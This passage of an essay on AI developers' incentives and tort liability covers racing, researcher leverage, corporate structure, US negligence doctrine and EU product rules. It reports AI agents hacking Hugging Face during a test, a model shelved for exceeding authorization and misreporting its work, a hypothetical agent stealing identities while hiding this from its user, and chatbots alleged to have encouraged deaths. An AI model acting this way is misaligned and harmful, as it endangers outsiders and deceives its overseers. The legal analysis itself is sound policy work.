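| Wait | $55 billion | $20 billion |
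| Release early, with no liability | $90 billion | $50 billion |
| Release early, with full liability | $50 billion | $10 billion |

Without liability, each company earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and earn $50 billion each, although they would earn $55 billion each if both waited. If each had to pay for the harm from its own release, it would earn more by waiting, whatever its rival did, and neither would need to trust the other. In this example, however, that is true only if a company expects to pay more than 87.5 percent of the harm. A company that expects to pay half still does better by releasing early, earning $70 billion if its rival waits and $30 billion if its rival also releases early. Stronger competition increases the share of the harm that a company must expect to pay before waiting becomes the better choice.

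A contract dispute in early 2026 shows the pressure on a single firm, which can lose business by limiting how its models are used while a rival takes similar work. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and kept to that position when the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models and labeled the company a supply chain risk. *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (Axios, 2026) reports that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, although it said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns. *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* (TechRadar) reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist pressure from the military. The dispute concerned the acceptable uses of a model, though, and does not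 show that any company skimped on precautions against an accident.

Customers can also press a company directly to loosen its safeguards. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reports that when Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models in September 2026, it tried to address complaints about cost and excessive refusals of legitimate requests, among other complaints. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, so they had to persuade investors that they were growing quickly and governments that they were safe.

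### The bargaining power of researchers

Staff at an AI company have more power over their employer than staff at most businesses do. Nottingham estimates in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?* that fewer than 100 people in the world have the skill to lead the research needed for superintelligence. Many of them care about things other than money and won't necessarily join whichever company pays the most. If a dozen of them threatened to leave over a dangerous release, the company could not easily replace them, and Kovarik's problem of the lone dissenter would matter much less.

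Employees who coordinate can have strong bargaining power, but they will use it for whatever they want at the time, which may or may not be more precaution. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned, and within five days the board agreed to reinstate him. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the three board members who lost their seats were those focused on the safety of human-level AI. Many employees also had a financial interest in the company's survival, since a planned sale of their shares depended on it.

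The risk of losing staff may have pushed OpenAI toward precaution in August 2026, when it paused some of its work on models after finding that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in its upcoming model, Astra. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have followed without the pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Freedman is an outsider, however, and OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, including its models' attack on Hugging Face the month before.

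OpenAI then canceled the October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, in the Milwaukee Sun, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. This is the clearest case from 2026 of a frontier developer giving up a planned release after its own safety tests, and it is evidence against the claim that these companies always put revenue first.

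The decision to shelve the agent is less informative about harm to strangers, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product. Many of its mistakes would have hurt customers, so a company that cared only about profit might have shelved it too. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that endangered only outsiders.

### Founders and public-benefit companies

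The people who control a company may not want to maximize profit. Founders sometimes keep control after selling most of the shares, and then need not fear that investors will replace them for refusing to sacrifice safety for growth.

Anthropic has gone furthest in this direction. Fortune described the arrangement in October 2026 in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost every other matter, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company they own carries 50.1 percent of the vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and they would keep that vote after doing so.

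Under this structure, shareholders would find it very hard to force Anthropic to release a model that its leaders considered unsafe. The leaders could still choose to release one, so the structure's effect on safety depends on how a few people use their discretion and what they believe about the risk. Customers can also still leave, and investors can still decline to buy the next issue of shares. Anthropic acknowledged this kind of pressure when it wrote that without global coordination, companies would have to make hard safety decisions "under competitive and geopolitical pressures" (quoted by The Next Web in *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*).

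The directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, although courts give them wide latitude in deciding what serves those interests. Kovarik lists the duty to shareholders among the forces that push companies towards profit, but suspects that it may be partly a convenient excuse. That excuse is weaker for Anthropic and OpenAI because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter.

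The public benefit corporation form gives outsiders very little protection. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. A person injured by an AI model could not bring that claim, though tort law gives them one of their own. A reader who replied to Nottingham also pointed out that the companies need enormous sums for computing, which gives them a strong incentive to keep investors happy. The form therefore allows directors to spend money on the safety of outsiders but rarely compels them to.

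Nottingham sees a danger in treating AI companies as public-interest bodies, because a company could then cite its mission as a reason not to pay for the harm it does. If the mission produces large public benefits, a government could subsidize them openly and still make the company pay for accidents.

### When every company thinks it is the careful one

Some employees dislike the risk their company takes but think the world would be worse off without the company. A reader made this point to Kovarik and considered it at least as important as Kovarik's own mechanisms. On this view, if a careful company went bankrupt, a less responsible one would take its place. While the careful company has money and influence, it can argue for good laws, adopt cheap safety measures that its replacement would skip, and show others that the measures are affordable. The reader also found it worrying that people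 at so many AI companies believe this about their own.

Employees of more than one AI company could be right that their own company's success reduces the risk, even though only one company can be the most careful. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, could each be safer than some third company that would otherwise win their customers. But any one employee's confidence is poor evidence, because employees of rival companies share the belief and have similar reasons to think well of their own company, including friendships, pay and years of work.

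The belief also depends on whether the careful company replaces a careless one or operates alongside it. Suppose a company's models carry an 8 percent risk of catastrophe and its rival's carry 10 percent. If the company replaces the rival, the risk falls from 10 percent to 8. If both keep operating and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 17.2 percent. The company's own progress may also make its rival hurry.

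A company's conduct is a better guide to its caution than its sincerity. If it wants to lead so that it can be careful, it should be willing to give up some of its lead when its tests look bad. By that measure, the ranking of companies can change quickly. Axios described OpenAI's August pause as something of a role reversal, since Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two in public, had just said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic may have been right, but few outsiders could check. If both companies had to pay for the harm they caused, the one that was really safer would expect to pay less, so its care would give it an advantage over a careless rival.

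### How liability would enter a company's decisions

Liability makes risky choices more expensive for a company, regardless of who works there. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can either release a model now, with a 10 percent chance of an accident that does $300 billion of harm to strangers, or remove the risk by waiting six months, at a cost of $10 billion. If it won't have to pay for the harm, releasing now saves it $10 billion. If it expects to pay in full, releasing now costs it $30 billion on average, so even a chief executive who doesn't care about strangers would wait.

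Liability does not correct a company's optimism, so it still matters who estimates the risk. If selective hiring has left the company with staff who put the chance at 2.5 percent, they will calculate an expected liability of $7.5 billion and release the model, unless an outsider such as an investor or insurer makes a separate estimate and charges for the risk.

Liability would give worried employees an argument that does not depend on shared values. A safety researcher who warns, based on test results, that a model might hurt strangers is asking colleagues to give up revenue for someone else's benefit. If the company would have to pay for that harm, the researcher could present the same results as a forecast of its losses. In Gao's account, safety work at OpenAI wins support when it prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product. Liability could extend that support to preventing failures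 that hurt people who are not customers, because those failures would also be expensive.

Liability would also bring in the company's lawyers. A general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, usually advises the chief executive and the board directly, and can object to a release that could lead to ruinous lawsuits without having a view about superintelligence. In a negligence case, the plaintiff's lawyers will look for evidence that the company knew of a danger and ignored a reasonable precaution, such as an unanswered warning from a safety team. A company lawyer therefore has good reason to insist that someone answer such a warning, preferably by fixing the problem.

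But lawyers may find it cheaper to prevent the warning from being written. They can tell staff to keep their doubts out of email, route safety discussions through the legal department in the hope of keeping them confidential, and restrict what researchers share with outside evaluators. That would worsen the compartmentalization Kovarik describes. The temptation is greater where liability depends on what the company knew than where it must pay regardless. Courts and legislatures can also reduce this temptation by treating a failure to test or keep records as negligence in itself.

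Liability can also reduce the value of shares that staff own. An employee with $5 million of shares in the $500 billion company would lose about $3 million if it had to pay the full $300 billion. If investors correctly expected a $30 billion liability, the shares would be worth about $300,000 less before any accident. Employees who might have accepted a gamble because they were paid in shares would then have a reason to question it. The effect is strongest in a publicly traded company, because it must disclose major risks to investors and its share price changes every day. The effect is weak if employees can sell their shares long before the harm occurs.

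None of this would change Kovarik's original choice. If Option A destroys the world, no court will be left to order payment, and even in lesser disasters a company can pay no more than its assets are worth. Liability has to prevent harm by influencing the much larger set of decisions in which something could go badly wrong but both the victims and the company would survive.

### Making executives and directors pay

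A company's owners normally have limited liability. They can lose the money they put into its shares, but the company's victims cannot take their houses or savings to cover what the company owes. Courts rarely make exceptions, mainly when the owners have abused the corporate form. Suppose a founder holds $10 billion in shares and has already sold another $1 billion worth. If a disaster bankrupts the company, the founder loses the $10 billion but keeps the $1 billion, however many people die. Personal liability would put that $1 billion at risk too, which is why it matters most when the company cannot pay.

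Limited liability protects people only as owners, so they remain liable for their own wrongs. An employee who carelessly drives a company van into a cyclist owes the cyclist damages, and so does the employer. Victims could likewise sue an executive who personally ordered the release of a model after seeing tests that showed a serious danger to the public. They would have to show that the executive took part in the wrong, because seniority alone does not make someone responsible for a subordinate's carelessness. That may be hard to prove in a large company, where many people contribute to a release. Plaintiffs usually have little reason to try, because the company has far more money than its executives.

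Directors face a different kind of claim, because they owe the company a duty to oversee its major risks and shareholders can sue them on its behalf. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the company's most important risk. A frontier developer's board that never asked for the results of dangerous-capability tests could face a similar claim. The duty discourages compartmentalizing information, because it gives directors a legal reason to make sure that bad news reaches them.

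These suits are hard to win. The plaintiff must show bad faith, such as making no real attempt at oversight or knowingly ignoring warnings. A board that set up a reasonable system but misjudged the danger will usually escape liability. Any damages go to the company rather than to the people it injured. Companies also buy insurance for their directors and officers, and often promise to cover their legal costs, so they seldom pay much themselves.

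A legislature could make personal liability stricter, for instance by holding the chief executive responsible for failing to carry out required tests and forbidding the company to reimburse the damages. The person making the decision would then find it harder to dismiss the threat as a cost for shareholders. But no individual could pay for more than a small fraction of the damage from a mass disaster. Most people also dislike risk much more when their own savings are at stake, so executives might block releases whose benefits to the public clearly outweighed the danger.

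Personal liability could also affect who takes the job. A cautious person who thinks the chance of disaster is 10 percent has more reason to refuse than an optimist who puts it at 1 percent. Kovarik fears the same selection effect in hiring. Making safety staff personally liable for the models they sign off on would be especially likely to drive away the people whose judgment the company most needs. The case for personal liability is stronger for those who have the authority to stop a release and who profit from going ahead.

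## What harm would courts make an AI developer pay for today?

AI has not yet caused mass harm, so estimates of what a court would award have to start from older accident cases and lawsuits over smaller injuries. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer from the research organization RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) conclude that developers already face considerable liability in the United States, particularly if they neglect rigorous safety procedures. They are much less sure how any one case would end, because each state has its own tort law and juries would apply broad standards such as "reasonable care" to unfamiliar facts. A computer worm that did damage in 40 states could lead to lawsuits in many of them, under different rules.

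*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that no American law gives software a general exemption from tort liability. The best-known immunity for internet companies, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, covers what users post on a website.

Negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to Ramakrishnan. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which made the Brooklyn blasters pay, probably does not apply. Courts have generally refused to impose it on companies that sell dangerous products, such as guns, because the danger comes from how buyers use them. Judges are also reluctant to apply it to common activities, and highly capable AI models may soon be common. Most victims would therefore have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Which of these is hardest to prove depends on how the harm happened.

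### When a criminal uses the model

Suppose a criminal uses a model to write a worm, as in the misuse case that van der Merwe and colleagues imagine, and the worm disables hospital computers and patients die. The developer would blame the criminal, but according to the RAND primer, most American courts would still hold the developer liable if it carelessly enabled a crime it could reasonably have foreseen. Some courts, however, require that the crime was especially easy to foresee, and others sometimes refuse to impose liability even for foreseeable crimes. States have disagreed in this way about guns and may well disagree about AI.

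Courts are reluctant to impose liability partly because almost anything useful can help a criminal. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that a buyer has a driver's license. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers, and finds it implausible that the developer should have to pay just for releasing it. The case for liability is stronger if the model wrote the malware itself and the developer left out safeguards that its competitors use.

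A developer's own research can make it harder for the developer to deny that it foresaw the crime. If it has published tests of its model's hacking ability, it can't easily claim to be surprised that a hacker took an interest in the model. It could still argue that nobody had carried out that kind of attack before, but that argument would stop working after the first such attack.

OpenAI has made a similar defense in a suit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman sued the company in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the attack beforehand and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped it.

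If a court accepts that the developer had a duty, the victims must show that the developer was careless. If most other developers test for dangerous abilities, monitor how people use their models and guard the models against theft, a jury can treat a failure to do so as strong evidence of carelessness. A company that adopts and publicizes a new precaution can therefore raise the legal standard for its rivals.

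In theory, companies cannot escape liability just because their whole industry takes few precautions. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device. Even so, a jury would more readily find a company liable if it took fewer precautions than its rivals than if it took the same ones.

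Causation may be the hardest thing to prove in a misuse case, because the victims have to identify the model and the worm's code may not show which one wrote it. If the criminal used a model on the developer's servers, the developer may have a record of the conversation, which a court can order it to produce. If the criminal downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and ran it on a private computer, the developer would have no such record. The criminal may also have removed the safeguards or retrained the model, which would give the developer another defense.

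A plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. If the worm could equally well have come from any of three companies' models, there is only a one in three chance that any particular company was responsible, so the victims would lose against all of them.

Courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff said she developed a tumor because her mother took the drug DES during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not tell which had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to seek damages from several manufacturers in proportion to their shares of the market. But those companies had all used the same formula, whereas AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards. Several other states have rejected the rule even for DES.

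Even a victim who identifies the model must show that the attack would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. The developer can reply that the criminal would have used another model, and this becomes more plausible as dangerous abilities spread. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that open-source Chinese models would have the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. If every developer can point to its rivals' models, victims may struggle to hold any developer liable, even though the criminal needed one of their models.

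### When an agent malfunctions

Some of these problems disappear when an AI agent causes harm on its own. If a user tells an agent to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, the developer can't blame a human criminal, and the user's records may show which agent did it. The main dispute would be whether the developer was careless.

Weil argues in his Noema essay that courts are unlikely to ask whether it was reasonable to train and deploy a powerful but poorly understood model at all. If he is right, a developer that took every known precaution would owe nothing when its model did something nobody could have predicted.

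Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also looked for an AI developer that defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers instead said they took reasonable precautions.

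Ramakrishnan's argument is convincing for a model that its developer knew was very dangerous. It is less clear what a jury would do about a useful model with a small risk of disaster, especially if several rivals had released similar ones. Jurors could blame the developer for releasing such a model only if they decided that its risk outweighed its benefits, whereas *Lance* concerned a drug that allegedly had no acceptable use.

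Most of the evidence of carelessness is in the company's own test results, emails and logs. A plaintiff can get it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents, but usually needs lawyers and technical experts to make use of it. Ramakrishnan expects a victim of an egregious malfunction could usually find enough evidence to reach a jury, but he worries that the expense will lower settlements and deter some victims from suing. He therefore wants courts to let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction itself, as they already do when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto someone in the street.

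The economic-loss rule would be a further obstacle for the owners of the hacked bank accounts. Negligence law requires people to avoid injuring others or damaging their property, but it requires them to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was negligent. A human salesperson who did this would be liable for fraud. The agent is not a legal person, so the customer cannot sue it, and the developer had no duty to protect the customer from this kind of loss. Negligence law similarly limits claims for emotional distress without physical injury.

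The economic-loss rule could exclude much of the harm in a large disaster from what a developer must pay for. In October 2015, a gas storage well near Los Angeles began leaking, and thousands of residents left their homes, some for months. Local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected these claims because the leak had not injured the businesses' owners or damaged their property. If an AI agent shut down a region's power grid, its developer might have to pay for deaths and ruined machinery but not for most of the lost wages and sales.

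Public bodies that bear the cost of harm to others may also recover nothing. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against Meta, TikTok and other companies over children's mental health. A city that spent heavily on emergency services after an AI disaster could have similar difficulty recovering that money.

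Products liability would make some claims easier to prove, because the plaintiff could focus on a defect in the model rather than the company's conduct. But Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Lawyers therefore plead both strict products liability and negligence. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for instance, accuses OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn under each theory. Even if AI models are products, products liability generally applies only to commercial sale or distribution. It would not cover stolen models, models the developer uses only internally, or many of the models it gives away.

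### When the harm starts inside the company

OpenAI has acknowledged that its models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so causation would be fairly easy to prove. Products liability would probably not apply, because the attack did not come from a product that OpenAI had sold. Negligence law would apply, because a company must take reasonable care not to damage other people's property when it runs experiments.

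Hugging Face could have difficulty recovering damages if it mainly lost staff time and money spent on the investigation, because a court might call that loss purely financial. If the same models had broken into a hospital's network and patients had died, the deaths would clearly count as a legal injury. So a developer may owe very little for a near miss, even if it was just as careless as a developer that caused a disaster.

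Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI over the attack in September 2026 without relying on negligence. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST sued under California's unfair competition law, saying it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. It wants a court order (an injunction) forbidding OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorized access to computers. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

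LASST also alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, and that its employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or willful blindness. In support, it says the company turned off the agents' cyber guardrails and gave them tasks they could not solve as intended. A negligence plaintiff would need to prove only that a reasonable company would have acted differently, not that anyone knew what would happen.

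OpenAI could not avoid liability by saying that the agents acted on their own, because California banned that defense in 2025. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, worry that talk of "rogue" agents could still help the company by drawing investigators' attention to the model's behavior and away from how the company designed the test and what its managers decided. A plaintiff would need evidence of those decisions to prove negligence.

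### Lawsuits over deaths

The most developed AI cases concern people who died after talking to chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies. The companies asked a federal court to dismiss the case.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the Constitution. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death,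 and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

*Raine v. OpenAI* contains more direct allegations about precaution. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued that August. As Ramakrishnan recounts, they allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the launch of GPT-4o to May 13, 2024, to beat Google's Gemini by one day. They say this squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. In its answer, OpenAI denied causing Raine's death, blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

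The Raine family alleges that OpenAI shortened its testing, and several other suits against the company make similar allegations. If a rushed release led to mass harm, the victims would also look for evidence of shortened testing, and safety staff who had asked for more time would be valuable witnesses. Plaintiffs have a reason to look for such evidence even where the law does not require it, because proof of egregious conduct can lead to punitive damages.

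The number of suits is growing quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints filed against the company on October 13 and 14, 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The Florida Attorney General (2026) had filed a related suit in June. Iowa's complaint includes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so at least one state is already challenging what a developer does before release.

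Private plaintiffs filed the other five. Tech Justice Law (2026) brought one of them, over the death of a 15-year-old, and California has combined many of the group's earlier cases into one proceeding. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT designed a schedule for a woman with epilepsy to reduce the medication keeping her alive.

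*Garcia* is evidence that a judge will let victims of AI reach discovery, and that a developer may prefer to settle rather than go to trial. But the case lacked most of the obstacles in a mass-harm case. The family knew which chatbot Setzer had used and could read what it had told him. He suffered a physical rather than financial injury, and no criminal had used the chatbot to harm him. The developer also had commercial reasons to protect its users that would not apply to strangers.

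Two other cases may be more informative about mass harm. In *First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation*, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a man's delusion that his mother was conspiring against him, and that he killed her as a result. The mother, like the victims in the other case, at Florida State University, did not choose to rely on what ChatGPT told someone else. Both cases raise the question of whether a developer must pay when another person does the killing.

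A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of many, so victims could share the cost of proving what a developer did. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* describes a proposed class action by women who say that Elon Musk's AI company let its Grok model generate sexual images of them. A federal judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas but did not rule on whether the company was liable. Courts are often reluctant to combine injury claims that depend on each victim's circumstances. Claims over a single worm or pathogen would have more in common than claims over many separate chatbot conversations.

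Judges may soon have more guidance from an AI project at the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow the institute's summaries of the law. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* names Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld of New York University as the project's reporters, the scholars who draft its text.

### The European Union

EU law will soon remove some of these obstacles. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for death, injury and some property damage that a defect causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless.

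The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence if the victim has a plausible claim. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the victim shows that this is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. A criminal's involvement does not reduce what the company owes the victim if a defect also contributed to the harm. A court would still have to decide whether giving a criminal useful help makes a model defective.

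The directive leaves large gaps in its coverage of mass harm. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital or a company such as Hugging Face could not. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, property used only for work, or free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. In most circumstances, a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defense could matter a great deal if a model behaved in a way that no known test would have revealed.

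The new rules cover products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill to do this in December 2025. A directive is an instruction to governments, so a victim generally cannot use it directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they can.

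A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who had to prove fault by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a developer's fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. This could have helped victims whom the product rules exclude, including businesses. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore still depend on the separate laws of the 27 member states.

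### From expected harm to expected liability

Each obstacle reduces what a careless developer can expect to pay. The table below uses invented figures for a US developer that failed to take reasonable care. Each percentage applies if the victims have overcome the obstacles to its left, so multiplying the percentages gives the share of the harm that the developer should expect to pay for.

| Case | Harm that damages cover | Victims prove causation | Court accepts a duty | Victims prove breach | Share the developer expects to pay |
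|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a model on the developer's servers | 60% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 13% |
| Misuse of a downloaded model | 60% | 10% | 60% | 70% | 2.5% |
| Malfunctioning agent | 60% | 80% | 100% | 80% | 38% |
| Harm from inside the company | 60% | 70% | 100% | 80% | 34% |

Together, the obstacles in the first row remove 87 percent of the liability, though none looks like it would defeat a claim by itself. The last two rows have higher totals mainly because no criminal is involved. The figures are for a careless developer because a careful one is supposed to pay nothing under negligence.

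These shares can be applied to Ramakrishnan's developer, which can adopt one of three safety regimes to reduce the risk of a $200 billion disaster. Suppose again that the developer could pay the full $200 billion, and that a court would accept only the $200 million comprehensive regime as reasonable care. If the developer chooses a cheaper regime, it pays for that regime plus its expected share of the harm. It chooses the comprehensive regime only if that share is at least 15 percent.

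The developer would therefore choose the comprehensive regime to prevent a malfunctioning agent or an accident inside the company. For misuse of a model on its own servers, it would choose the advanced regime, which costs about $176 million in total and leaves five times the risk. For misuse of a downloaded model, it would choose the basic regime, which costs about $60 million in total and leaves ten times the risk.

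Lawsuits can also make a developer pay more than these figures suggest. The RAND primer points out that the cost and uncertainty of a trial give a company a strong incentive to settle plausible claims, possibly including some it would have won. A developer facing suits in dozens of states might pay a great deal before any court decided whether it was at fault. The same uncertainty could make some developers too cautious and others ignore the risk. A developer that releases downloadable weights has the most reason to ignore it, because victims may never trace the harm to its model.

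## Should a developer pay only when it was at fault?

Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care owes its victims nothing, however many there are. Gabriel Weil thinks frontier developers should pay anyway, and has argued for strict liability in essays, articles and a state bill he helped design. Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence, provided that judges adapt it to AI. Both want it to be easier for victims to win than it is today. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, would make it harder. A frontier developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly, not if it was merely careless.

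### Failures that nobody knows how to prevent

Suppose someone tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities. It hides what it is doing, so the user could not have noticed. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, uses this example to show that victims who sue for negligence must name a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the theft. If nobody knows how to make such an agent reliably honest, they may be unable to name one. Ramakrishnan quotes Weil's 2026 manuscript *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, which says that in such cases there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken".

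The choice of rule also affects whether developers look for new safety methods. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that the reasonable care required by a negligence rule includes only well-established safety practices. A company that has adopted all of them would not reduce its liability by inventing a better one. Under strict liability, it would keep paying for accidents that existing methods fail to prevent, so it would have a reason to develop new ones. This matters more for AI than for older technologies because AI's established safety practices are recent and often fail. Weil concedes in his Noema essay that developers would still do too little safety research, since their rivals would share the benefits.

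Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would let the phishing victims win without naming a precaution the developer failed to take. They would have to prove that the agent did something that would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then pay, however careful it had been. Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, and many people doubt that an AI system knows or intends anything. Under the bill, the court would therefore presume that the agent had the required mental state if it would infer that state from the same conduct in a human, though the developer could contest the presumption.

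Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer carelessness from a malfunction would help the same victims. Many states already let a plaintiff in a products case rely on an obvious malfunction as evidence of a defect, and he would add a similar doctrine to negligence law. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. He suggests that a court could define a malfunction as behavior that would have been a serious crime or intentional tort if a person had done it, or as behavior that violated a clear expectation of safety. The phishing agent malfunctioned by either definition, while a medical chatbot that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis probably has not.

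One reason for the doctrine is that victims may struggle to find expert witnesses. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access to their models. But plaintiffs who don't have to prove carelessness have less reason to search a company's files, and such searches have helped to expose dangerous products in other industries. Ramakrishnan accepts this drawback, partly because he thinks it unfair to make people with good claims pay for investigations that benefit everyone else.

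The two proposals differ when the developer can show that it ran every known test and the agent passed. The developer still pays under the Rhode Island bill, but under the malfunction doctrine the jury may decide that it took reasonable care, in which case the victims get nothing. Ramakrishnan expects few developers to be in this position, because an egregious malfunction suggests that the developer either skipped a check or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. That inference is fair for a chatbot that encourages suicide in ordinary conversations, which testing should reveal, but weaker for an agent that behaves honestly in tests and steals only in rare circumstances.

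Weil also points out that it is hard to prove that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused the harm. If the developer skipped a month of testing, victims have to show that the testing would have revealed the flaw and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove this.

Ramakrishnan argues that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), federal judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor fell overboard, and the captain chose not to search for him because nobody had seen him for more than five hours. The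 court made the defendant pay in full, although nobody could show that a search would have saved him. Ramakrishnan suspects that under strict liability, where plaintiffs needn't prove carelessness, judges might examine causation more closely and dismiss more claims. He calls this speculative, and no AI case has tested it.

### The decision to build or release at all

Weil expects courts to judge how carefully a developer released a model but not whether it should have released the model at all, much as they treat a trip in an SUV. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for any harm to strangers, so it would release the model only if its own gain outweighed the risk of that harm. Economists have long favored strict liability for this reason. In Noema, Weil argues that delaying release may be the only responsible course when a model could help someone build a biological weapon and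 the best available safeguards might not stop them.

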